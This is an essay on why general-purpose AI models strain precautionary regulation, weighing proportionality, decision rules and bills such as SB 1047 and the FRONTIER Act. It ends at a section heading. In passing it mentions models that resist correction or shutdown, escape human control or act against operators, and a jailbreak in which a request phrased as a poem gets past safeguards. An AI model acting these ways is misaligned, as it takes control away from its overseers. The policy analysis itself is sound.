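# Why general-purpose AI models strain precautionary regulation

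## What precautionary rules do, and what makes a model general-purpose

A precautionary rule restricts a product or activity that might cause harm, before anyone has proved that it does. Governments have written such rules for pesticides, medicines and food additives, and are now deciding whether to write them for general-purpose AI models, the large trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such rules fit these models awkwardly because a pesticide has one purpose, while the same AI model can draft a contract, tutor a child, find a flaw in a bank's software and perhaps help somebody make a weapon.

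The case for precaution rests largely on past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the standard example of asbestos. For years officials disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had scientific proof of the link. When the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify restriction before proof. It has no single agreed text. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a common structure made up of a condition about the harm, a condition about how much anyone needs to know, and a remedy. Alan Randall, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, expresses this structure as a formula in which evidence above some level E, of a threat above some level T, calls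 for a remedy above some level R. Most disputes about precaution are about where to set those three levels.

Governments adopted the best-known weak version in the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A state therefore can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to wait, but it can still choose which measure to adopt and reject one that costs too much for what it achieves.

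A decade earlier, the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) set a much stronger rule. Anyone proposing an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed." The SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, which some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. This usually means that the proponent has to show safety up to some threshold, where previously the opponent had to show harm up to some threshold. Critics sometimes take it to mean that the proponent must prove absolute safety.

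Critics also complain that the weak versions are trivial and that the strong ones are self-defeating, since restrictions can themselves do harm. The principle's defenders still debate how much a precautionary rule should care about the benefits it gives up, and an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates the question. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. Officials can add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others think the lake will recover by itself, and a third group thinks it will die whatever anyone does. The treatment harms animals that drink the water, which counts as −5, and the death of the lake counts as −12.

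| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Officials who follow the decision rule maximin choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They would do nothing, since −12 is better than −17. Under another rule, minimax regret, they compare each option with the best one available in the same circumstances and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Doing nothing falls 7 points short if the treatment would have worked, while treating the lake never falls more than 5 short, so they would treat it. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case and prefers maximin. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

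Even maximin's defenders limit its use. Stephen Gardiner would apply it only where nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the threats are realistic, the rejected options could end unacceptably, and the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees. A government deciding about a technology with thousands of uses may well not meet that last condition, although someone buying insurance easily does.

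The European Commission took a middle course in its 2000 *Communication on the precautionary principle*. It said that measures must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk, which "rarely exists". Officials should weigh the benefits and costs of acting against those of not acting, look for less restrictive measures that protect equally well (such as reducing exposure or tightening controls), and revisit the decision as the science develops. The Commission accepted that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response, though it may be disproportionate in other cases. It also counted much milder steps, such as funding research or warning the public, as precautionary.

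### Hazard and risk

Proportionality is hard to apply without distinguishing hazard from risk, as food and chemical regulators routinely do. The *hazard* entry in the glossary of EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the likelihood that the harm will occur under specific conditions, such as how much of a contaminant a food contains and how often people eat it. Regulators usually also count the size of the harm as part of the risk.

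Household bleach has the same hazardous properties wherever it is used, but the risk it poses depends on the dose and the circumstances. Its active ingredient, sodium hypochlorite, reacts with ammonia to produce chloramines, toxic gases that cause coughing, shortness of breath and chest pain, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*. Suppliers also use sodium hypochlorite to disinfect public drinking water, as the British government notes in *Sodium hypochlorite general information*. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, tells households that cannot boil their water in an emergency to add 8 drops of 6% bleach to each gallon.

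The hazard is also not fully understood. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has found no human data on whether sodium hypochlorite causes cancer, and too little data from laboratory animals to judge. The British guidance nevertheless states that it is not thought to cause cancer in people. A rule that required regulators to understand a chemical's hazards fully before allowing its use would make it hard to permit sodium hypochlorite in tap water.

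Some bodies do give hazard more weight. NPIC's *Pesticide Hazard vs. Risk*, a fact sheet from a US pesticide information service, describes the same cancer agency as one of them, because its task is to identify causes of cancer rather than to estimate how many people will get it. Its list of causes is fine as long as nobody reads it as a ranking of dangers in daily life.

The distinction applies fairly directly to AI. A model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous is a hazard. The risk also depends on who can reach the model, what safeguards are in place, whether the person asking could do the laboratory work, and what they could have learned without the model.

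### Precaution on a product with one purpose

The EU and many other countries require drugs, pesticides and food additives to be approved before sale, which the European Commission described as one way of applying the precautionary principle. The law treats these substances as hazardous until the company shows otherwise, so the company has to pay for the studies, and the authorities may not approve a substance until they can evaluate its health risk with sufficient certainty. For most other products in the EU, consumers and their associations usually have to demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, though officials can shift the burden to a producer case by case.

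The toxicologist's work shows why the method suits such products. Researchers find a level of exposure that is acceptable in animal experiments, then divide it, usually by 100, to allow for uncertainties such as the chance that humans are more sensitive than the animals. The result is a reference dose for people, which a regulator can compare with the amount they are likely to swallow or breathe. The precaution is in the factor of 100, which officials can lower when better data come in. To use this method, the regulator must know what the substance is for and roughly how people will be exposed to it.

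A refusal usually causes one kind of loss. Farmers lose a way of killing a particular pest, for example, and often turn to another product. The European Commission told officials to consider safer substitutes when choosing a measure. The Commission also banned exports of British beef to reduce the spread of BSE ("mad cow disease"), and the Court of Justice held in 1998 that EU institutions could protect people's health without waiting until the reality and seriousness of the risk were fully apparent. The ban badly hurt British farmers, but shoppers elsewhere again had substitutes, since they could buy beef from other countries or eat something else.

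Substitutes do not always exist. Refusing a drug for a disease that has no other treatment can lead to deaths. Even then, regulators can name the benefit they are giving up and estimate its size.

### What makes a model general-purpose

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the program that runs them. Training sets the numbers. An older kind of model, called task-specific, is built for one job, such as predicting which borrowers will repay. The developer collects past cases with known outcomes and adjusts the model until its predictions match those outcomes. Someone who wants a model for a different job usually builds a new one.

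General-purpose models are built differently. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) singles out self-supervision as perhaps their most distinctive feature. The developer hides words in a huge amount of text and trains the model to fill them in, so the text itself supplies the right answers. To do this well across arbitrary text, the model has to form an internal representation of language that turns out to be useful for many other tasks, including ones nobody trained it for. Other companies can then adapt the model by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on their own examples. This doesn't require them to know how the original developer built the model, or the developer to know what they want it for.

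The EU AI Act of 2024 gave the category a legal definition. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that shows "significant generality", can do many different tasks competently, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications, regardless of how the provider puts it on the market. The article mentions self-supervision at scale as a typical way of training such a model but does not require it. A model meets the definition through its breadth of ability, and the definition does not refer to any purpose.

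This disrupts the kind of testing that works for a pesticide. With a credit-scoring model, an evaluator can hold back some past cases and count how many the model gets right. A general-purpose model has no single job to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues consider the link between those scores and performance on real tasks often quite tenuous. Concerns also vary with the use. Screening job applicants raises questions of discrimination, writing children's stories raises questions of suitable content and creative rights, and writing code raises concerns about security flaws.

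### Model, system, use and developer

Everyday talk about "an AI" blurs distinctions that the law has to make between developers, models, systems and uses. OpenAI is a developer, which means it trains models. Its Codex is a system that connects a model to tools so that it can write code and operate a computer. Repairing a hospital's booking software with Codex is one use of that system, and writing a program to steal passwords is another. The same model can support both uses and also answer questions in a chat window. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, warns that such agentic systems, which act on a computer with some independence, pose different risks from the models inside them and can fall outside rules written for models alone.

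Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training establishes a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them, though no single application reveals them all. The serious capabilities they list include offensive hacking, behaviour that resists correction or shutdown, and meaningful help toward chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A homework tutor and a tool for biologists built on the same model may therefore share a dangerous ability that isn't apparent in either product, unless someone has removed it or blocked access to it.

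A rule can target models, their uses, or their developers. A rule on models applies because of a model's properties, such as what it can do or how much computation went into training it. A rule on uses applies because of what a person does with a model, and a rule on developers applies because of which company is building it. So far, most lawmakers outside the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have regulated conduct. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which include the EU but not those two countries, prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

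Many proposed rules on models cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This group changes with every round of releases, so a model can leave the frontier without losing any of its abilities.

How a developer releases a model matters as much as what the model can do. Most frontier companies keep the weights on computers they control and offer access through an interface. The company can then screen users' requests and the model's answers, close an account, or withdraw the model. It can also choose its customers. Sexton reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their latest models to selected companies and organisations, because the models were very good at finding and exploiting security flaws and those organisations needed time to patch their software.

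Other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run such an open-weight model privately, fine-tune it for a local language or a specialist trade, and remove its safeguards. If a regulator later finds a dangerous ability in the model, it can forbid people to distribute or use it, but neither the regulator nor the developer can recall or shut off the copies people already have.

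### What people use the models for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David Deming and colleagues, is the best-known large count of everyday AI use, though it covers a single product. Software classified a representative sample of conversations without any person reading them. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming made up a relatively small share. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. The figures are more than a year old and come from consumer accounts, so they leave out business use through the API and people's use of open-weight models at home.

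## The argument that precaution against a model removes its benefits too

A government that withdrew the model behind ChatGPT, because it could help somebody make a weapon, would also end the everyday conversations that Chatterji and colleagues counted. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, make this objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that restricting the companies behind dual-use tools, which have both beneficial and harmful applications, can cut off the wider public in order to stop a small number of bad actors. In steps, the argument goes:

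1. The hazard comes from abilities in the model's weights.
2. The same abilities serve many beneficial uses.
3. A restriction on the model applies to all of its uses.
4. Precaution must be proportionate to the risk.
5. So a hazard alone does not justify restricting the model.

Premises 1 to 3 are largely empirical, since they concern how models and restrictions work in practice. Premise 4 is about what governments ought to do, so no experiment could settle it.

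### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is mostly right, because every product built on a model inherits the abilities that training gave it. But an attack usually takes more than a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that somebody planning a biological attack must also get materials and specialised equipment, and have skills that people learn only through practice. If a model doesn't help with these, a dangerous ability in its weights may add little risk.

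Premise 2 is strongest where the same ability has both harmful and beneficial uses, as in computer security. For years, attackers and defenders have had free programs that find software flaws at a scale no human can match. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, these became core defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing. A regulator who had kept these programs from attackers would also have kept them from defenders. Harmful and beneficial uses overlap much less elsewhere. A student who wants help with an essay does not need a model that can explain how to make a virus more contagious, so a developer might remove or block that ability without the student noticing, though a vaccine researcher might notice.

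Premise 3 is true of a ban on release, but not of a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those in a restricted area) or of trusted access (which gives vetted users abilities that the public cannot have). Lawmakers who regulate models may still end up with rules that cover everything. Wang and colleagues explain that a model's many applications have no purpose in common, which leaves regulators to rely on technical properties such as its size or training computation. These are easy to measure but are often poor proxies for harm, and the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance." Open-weight models are a harder case because users can remove safeguards, so the regulator may have to choose between allowing publication and forbidding it.

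Someone who takes the *World Charter for Nature* literally would reject premise 4, at least for activities whose adverse effects nobody fully understands. European law accepts proportionality but gives some interests more weight than others. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international duty to regulate AI, cites an EU court ruling that precaution gives public health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. That ruling is a good answer to an AI company complaining about lost revenue, but it is less useful against a hospital that has lost a diagnostic tool, because health is then at stake on both sides.

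The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is modest. Under proportionality, officials must compare what is lost through a restriction with the risk it removes, and they cannot do this if all they know is that a hazard exists. The argument still allows them to restrict a model when the risk is large and no milder measure would work. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification for it where less restrictive options exist.

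### The sums in an invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's benefits are worth B = 100 and that, without any restriction, it would cause expected harm H in the same units. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. The loss under each policy is the benefits it blocks plus the expected harm that remains. A targeted safeguard blocks 5% of the benefits and leaves 10% of the harm, so the loss is 5 + 0.1H. A ban removes all the harm and all the benefits, so the loss is 100. If nothing is done, the loss is H.

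| Expected harm H | Do nothing | Targeted safeguard | Ban | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5.2 | 100 | Do nothing |
| 40 | 40 | 9 | 100 | Safeguard |
| 200 | 200 | 25 | 100 | Safeguard |
| 950 | 950 | 100 | 100 | Safeguard and ban tie |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 205 | 100 | Ban |

The safeguard is better than doing nothing once the expected harm, H, exceeds about 5.6. The ban is better than the safeguard only when H exceeds 950, which is nine and a half times the benefits. An official who compared the ban only with doing nothing would choose the ban once H exceeded 100.

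These thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions, so the choice depends heavily on the error rates of real safeguards and the real cost of withdrawing a model. If the safeguard left half the harm instead of a tenth, the ban would be the better choice above 190. If the ban cost only 30, because most users could switch to a similar model, it would be the better choice above 250. If the ban itself left 10% of the harm, because other developers offered the same ability, it would never be better than the safeguard.

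British safety regulation uses a test that favours strict measures more. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers could argue that their systems are safe, describes the standard of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a risk may stop when going further would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In the example, moving from the safeguard to the ban gives up another 95 units of benefit. At H = 40, the move removes only 4 more units of harm, a ratio of almost 24 to 1, which looks grossly disproportionate. At H = 500, the ratio is 1.9 to 1, and an official applying the British test might well choose the ban even though the safeguard results in a smaller total loss.

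Someone who fears catastrophe can accept this arithmetic and still want the ban, most simply because they estimate H to be high. If they value human extinction at −1,000,000 on this scale, a probability of only 0.1% brings H to 1,000, which is enough to justify the ban. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe may even appear infinite. If it is treated as infinite, the calculation stops being useful, because any chance of catastrophe, however negligible, would outweigh any benefit, and so would any chance that the ban itself led to one.

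The believer may also doubt that the safeguard would remove 90% of the harm. A classifier that blocks users' dangerous requests may do nothing about a model that acts against its operators' intentions. If the safeguard has no effect on that danger, the choice is between a ban and doing nothing, and the threshold falls to 100.

Other people reject adding up expected harms. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for concentrating on bad outcomes. Risk-averse people give extra weight to worse scenarios even when they know the probabilities, much as a family might pay more than its expected loss to insure its house. Ambiguity-averse people assume unfavourable probabilities when they cannot assign precise ones.

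### When nobody can estimate the harm

For AI, the probabilities are often unknown. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes the unresolved question of which decision methods can support trade-offs when uncertainty is high and many impacts are hard to quantify. The choice of method can determine the result. Suppose that H in the invented example now stands for the harm that would actually occur, and is known only to lie between 0 and 1,500.

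| | Cost if H = 0 | Cost if H = 1,500 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| Targeted safeguard | 5 | 155 | 55 |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Officials who follow maximin would choose the ban, because its worst cost is 100 and the safeguard's is 155. Officials who follow minimax regret would choose the safeguard, because it never costs more than 55 above the best option. A third approach treats every value in the range as equally likely. The average H is then 750, and the safeguard has the lowest average cost, at 80. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson considers this approach a fallacy because it creates an illusion of control over something nobody understands. The maximin and minimax regret choices also depend heavily on the top of the range. If the worst possible harm were 900, maximin would favour the safeguard, and if it were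 2,000, minimax regret would favour the ban.

The law professor Matthew Tokson thinks maximin is right for AI. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, cites a survey in which, by his account, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more. He treats the figure as an informed guess and argues that policymakers shouldn't wait for a precise one. Strict maximin could have led him to support much stricter rules, but the bill he supported, California's SB 1047, would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, far short of a ban. He also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits it impeded probably outweighed the harms.

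Gardiner's four conditions for using maximin come from the "core" precautionary principle he published in 2006. He took three from the political philosopher John Rawls and added the requirement that the threats be realistic. For AI, the most doubtful condition is that decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum.

He illustrates the idea with two offers. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone who didn't know the odds would take the second. The example works because the extra $50 matters so little. If the first offer could instead pay for an operation the chooser's child needed, the decision would be much harder.

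Medical and scientific benefits make AI more like that second case. Under a ban, the guaranteed minimum is roughly today's world, including its diseases. That may be acceptable to a healthy person but not to someone with an illness that no existing drug can treat, if the banned model would have helped researchers find one. A government that claimed to care little about such gains would be saying it cared little about those patients' lives.

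Gardiner's defenders can reply that "caring little" is relative to the stakes. Gardiner thought climate change met his conditions because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was said to be manageable, especially compared with the possible damage. The economist Jonathan Aldred, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, goes further and reads the condition as covering outcomes so bad that no gain could make up for them. On that reading, people can care a great deal about new medicines and still refuse to risk extinction for them. The same reasoning is harder to use against a model whose worst plausible effect is a very expensive cyberattack, because lives saved by medicine could make up for that.

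The breadth of the restriction matters too. If a government delays one model for a month while older ones stay available, medical research may lose little, and Gardiner's condition could be met. A permanent ban on every model above some level of ability could set that research back by years.

Steel's account of Gardiner also requires that the precaution be certain to prevent the catastrophe. A national ban would have difficulty meeting this requirement, since Kapoor and Narayanan expect adversaries, especially states, to be able to match frontier models within months. Steel's main objection is that the conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution involves almost no loss and is sure to avert disaster, many decision rules recommend it, so these cases give no guidance when the losses are serious. I find this persuasive for AI, where the dispute is about those losses.

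### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to precaution more generally. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) takes the strong version of the precautionary principle to require governments to regulate whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that because regulation creates risks of its own, the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating.

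One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Officials proposed to cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit might have killed over 100 people a year, but the new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Higher water bills might also drive people to private wells, which often have worse contamination. Regulation can also cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Some researchers estimate one death for every $15 million spent, which would come to about 13 a year. Sunstein acknowledges that such estimates are disputed, but if speculative risks justify precaution, these deaths have to be counted too.

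Long drug testing protects patients from unsafe medicines but also makes them wait for good ones. Banning an AI model could similarly delay treatments, and might push some users towards open-weight models with no safeguards. Sunstein thinks people overlook such harms partly because of loss aversion, their tendency to dislike losses more than they like equivalent gains. Nobody can identify the patients a missing drug would have saved, whereas the victims of a dangerous technology are visible.

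Alan Randall replies that Sunstein is attacking a straw man, because most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. His reply works well when banning a model might prevent a pandemic and would only slow down help with homework, but less well when the ban would also delay a vaccine.

Steel considers several other replies inadequate. Requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't help if the evidence that the precaution causes harm also meets it. Per Sandin suggests applying the principle only to the danger being addressed, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection without considering the chance of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm. Others argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good,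 but a government that issues a regulation is also acting, and is responsible for the harm the regulation causes.

Steel's answer is to define proportionality by two requirements. Consistency means the version of the principle officials use to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means they should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes one of his versions, under which society should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it could lead to catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. Steel argues that a carbon tax meets the consistency requirement under this version, because climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe.

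A ban on a model that could plausibly help someone start a pandemic would pass as well, unless the ban itself could plausibly lead to catastrophe. It might if it took away a tool that researchers needed to stop the next pandemic, but perhaps not if it only slowed progress on ordinary medicines. If both the ban and the safeguard passed, efficiency would favour the safeguard, provided that it counted as a significant restriction despite leaving a tenth of the harm. Steel would therefore accept the argument's conclusion only in part. A plausible route to catastrophe is enough to justify some restriction, even before anyone has estimated H, but the restriction need not cover the whole model.

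Officials also could not use the missing estimate as a reason to do nothing. Steel's most basic rule excludes any decision method that scientific uncertainty can paralyse, which he says includes cost-benefit analysis when no reliable probabilities are available.

Sunstein himself accepts precaution against the worst risks. His revised version of the precautionary principle, in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2012), begins with catastrophic risks, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* uses his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to defend regulating AI without conclusive evidence. But in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which deals with outcomes whose probabilities nobody can assign, he warns that eliminating the worst case can cause serious problems, such as the loss of very large benefits.

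Both men's proposals depend on deciding what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's book, complains that it leaves the word vague and offers no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. A ten-year delay in an effective cancer treatment could kill more people than most disasters, but the deaths would be spread over many years and countries. Officials using Steel's test would have to decide for themselves whether that counts as a catastrophe.

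## The case for restricting the model itself

Supporters of regulating models mostly accept that one model has thousands of good uses. They still want the law to cover the model itself, because they think it has some faults and dangers before anyone uses it, and that only the developer can do much about them.

Oli Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026) argues for regulating the models themselves in Britain, where sector regulators currently deal with AI at the point of use. He would keep that system and have a Labour government under Andy Burnham add safety requirements for the most powerful models, including compulsory testing before deployment. Most frontier companies have already agreed to such testing in voluntary principles named after Seoul, so much of his proposal would make existing commitments binding.

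### Why start with the developer

Suppose a chatbot drops its safeguards whenever a user phrases a request as a poem. The developer can retrain the model or filter its inputs, and every product built on the model improves at once. If the law instead puts the duty on the companies that use the model, each of them has to find the fault and work around it. Ritchie describes the choice as one between asking the frontier companies once and asking intermediaries thousands of times, when the intermediaries lack the expertise and the means to comply. He compares this with cars, where the law sets rules for drivers but also requires seatbelts.

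Users also can't thoroughly check the model they are relying on. A school can try out a tutoring program for an afternoon, but it can't examine the underlying model, and even if the weights were public, it would find only billions of numbers. Developers can't simply read a model's abilities off its weights either, but they have the staff and computers to run thousands of tests, and they can change the model when it fails one.

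Ritchie lists harms that he thinks only a developer can prevent. His case is easy to make for a model that starts sexual conversations with children, because no legitimate user loses anything when the developer removes that behaviour. It is harder to make for a model that helps somebody hack a bank, since defenders use the same ability. He also includes models that escape human control, which may happen without any misuse that a rule on uses could forbid.

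Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model once it is published, so the regulator's best chance to stop a dangerous ability from spreading comes before publication. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point, calling it the proliferation problem. This is a good argument for checking models before publication, but a weaker one for a general ban, since many models might pass.

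Rules on models may even leave users freer than rules on uses would. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer rules on developers, but they report that supporters of rules on models think the technology will spread faster if developers carry the burden of compliance, leaving everyone else free to use it as they see fit. They add that rules on uses can be just as onerous, and often much more so. A dentist who wants an AI system to answer the phone, for example, would rather have the developer do the paperwork. This advantage disappears if the rule keeps the model off the market.

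### One very large harm

Someone can accept all these everyday benefits and still think that one disaster would outweigh them. Ritchie cites AI executives' own estimates of the risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk of xAI puts the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. If engineers thought a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing and still wanted to sell it, Ritchie writes, "we would regulate the design of planes, and not just their use." He considers even a 1% chance of ending civilisation unconscionably high.

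The executives' odds are a good reason to take the subject seriously, but they are for AI as a whole, unlike the engineers' one in five, which is for the specific plane being inspected. A regulator deciding on a particular release needs to know how much danger that release adds, which for most models is probably far less than the executives' figures.

That number may be hard to get. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Derek Thompson gives a sympathetic account of the view that AI resembles electricity or the car, then asks what happens if that view is wrong. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." AI systems that write their own code might build better systems, which would in turn build better ones.

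Kapoor and Narayanan, replying to him in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, report that he finds AI "abnormal" because its dangers emerge unexpectedly and may be unknown even to its developers. He can understand a government responding with "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products and services". They complain that he doesn't say which regulations he means. Unexpected dangers are a strong reason to test models but a weaker reason to prohibit them, because nobody knows all of a new model's benefits in advance either.

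Companies already restrict models. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected businesses, Britain's AI Security Institute could examine it, but the British government had no formal say. Ritchie thinks a regulator answerable to Parliament should have made that decision. A researcher who can't get the model loses the same benefits whether a company or a state restricts it, so the objection about lost benefits applies equally to both.

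A more awkward objection is that a national rule may not protect the country that adopts it. If an American model helped someone start a pandemic, the virus would reach Britain even if Britain had banned the model, and Britain might have given up a tool for finding a cure. Ritchie grants that this objection has some merit. But he answers that making a killer virus is much easier than stopping one, because an attacker can keep trying while a vaccine has to work quickly, so having the model might not help much. He gives little evidence for this, and it may not hold for software flaws, which defenders can patch. His argument is stronger for harms that stay local. For example, a country can keep out a model that is easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, whatever other countries allow.

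### From licences to safety plans

The earliest prominent proposals for regulating frontier models were strict. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences that July as one way to enforce safety standards, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in their outline for an AI law. Congress enacted none of these proposals.

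California's legislature passed a milder bill in 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It applied to models whose training exceeded a threshold of computation and, after an amendment, of cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe two main parts. First, developers would have had to submit safety plans explaining how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", defined as certain outcomes involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Second, developers would have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages if a breach caused one.

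The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No official had to approve a release, so the developer would have judged the risk first and a court might have reviewed that judgement later. The court's review could have been proportionate, because American courts commonly weigh a risk against the burden of avoiding it when they decide whether somebody took reasonable care.

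Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of where people deployed them, such as in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It would therefore have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, while a small specialised model could be just as dangerous and escape the law.

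How a model is deployed helps predict some dangers, since a mistake matters more when the model recommends doses in a hospital than when it summarises meetings. But deployment is a poor guide to the harms that SB 1047 was mostly about, because somebody who wants help with a weapon can ask in an ordinary chat window.

Newsom's next decision is also hard to reconcile with his reasoning. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which applies to frontier developers regardless of where people deploy their models. Their main duties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025), are to publish documents on their safety practices and to have a channel for reporting severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can enforce it with civil penalties. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's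 duty of care or its prohibition on release, which suggests that the earlier bill's strictness mattered at least as much as its target. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A duty of care is again under consideration in Washington. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators put one in a draft bill that would also override state AI laws.

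### Light and heavy duties

A duty to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an accident is light, because people can keep using the model for everything while the developer complies. Approval requirements and bans are heavy, because they stop everyone from using the model, either until an official approves it or permanently. The objection that precaution removes the benefits along with the danger applies mainly to heavy duties. If a company has to spend a few million dollars on tests, its customers may pay slightly more, but they can still use the model for things like help with an essay.

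Light duties have the opposite weakness, because a test may reveal a danger that nobody has the power to stop. Britain's AI Security Institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk but can't compel it to act, or even to share its models. Ritchie compares the institute to a fire alarm in a building without sprinklers or fire exits. He also expects voluntary cooperation to weaken as models become more dangerous, partly because a warning from the institute could expose a company to negligence claims. Others fear that companies would tell the institute less if a regulator might act on what they disclosed. Ritchie takes this concern seriously, and would keep the institute and the regulator separate and strictly limit what they share.

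The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many others make a similar complaint in a letter to US Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They argue that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards, and they ask for mandatory independent audits.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, combined light duties with a strong reserve power. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the July text would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, restrictions and risks. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would have to hire a licensed outside organisation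 to assess them continuously.

That organisation would ask whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. This is close to the comparison that proportionality requires. But the summary gives no method for adding up the benefits of a model with thousands of uses, so the result would depend heavily on the assessor's judgement.

### What the bills would let the government block

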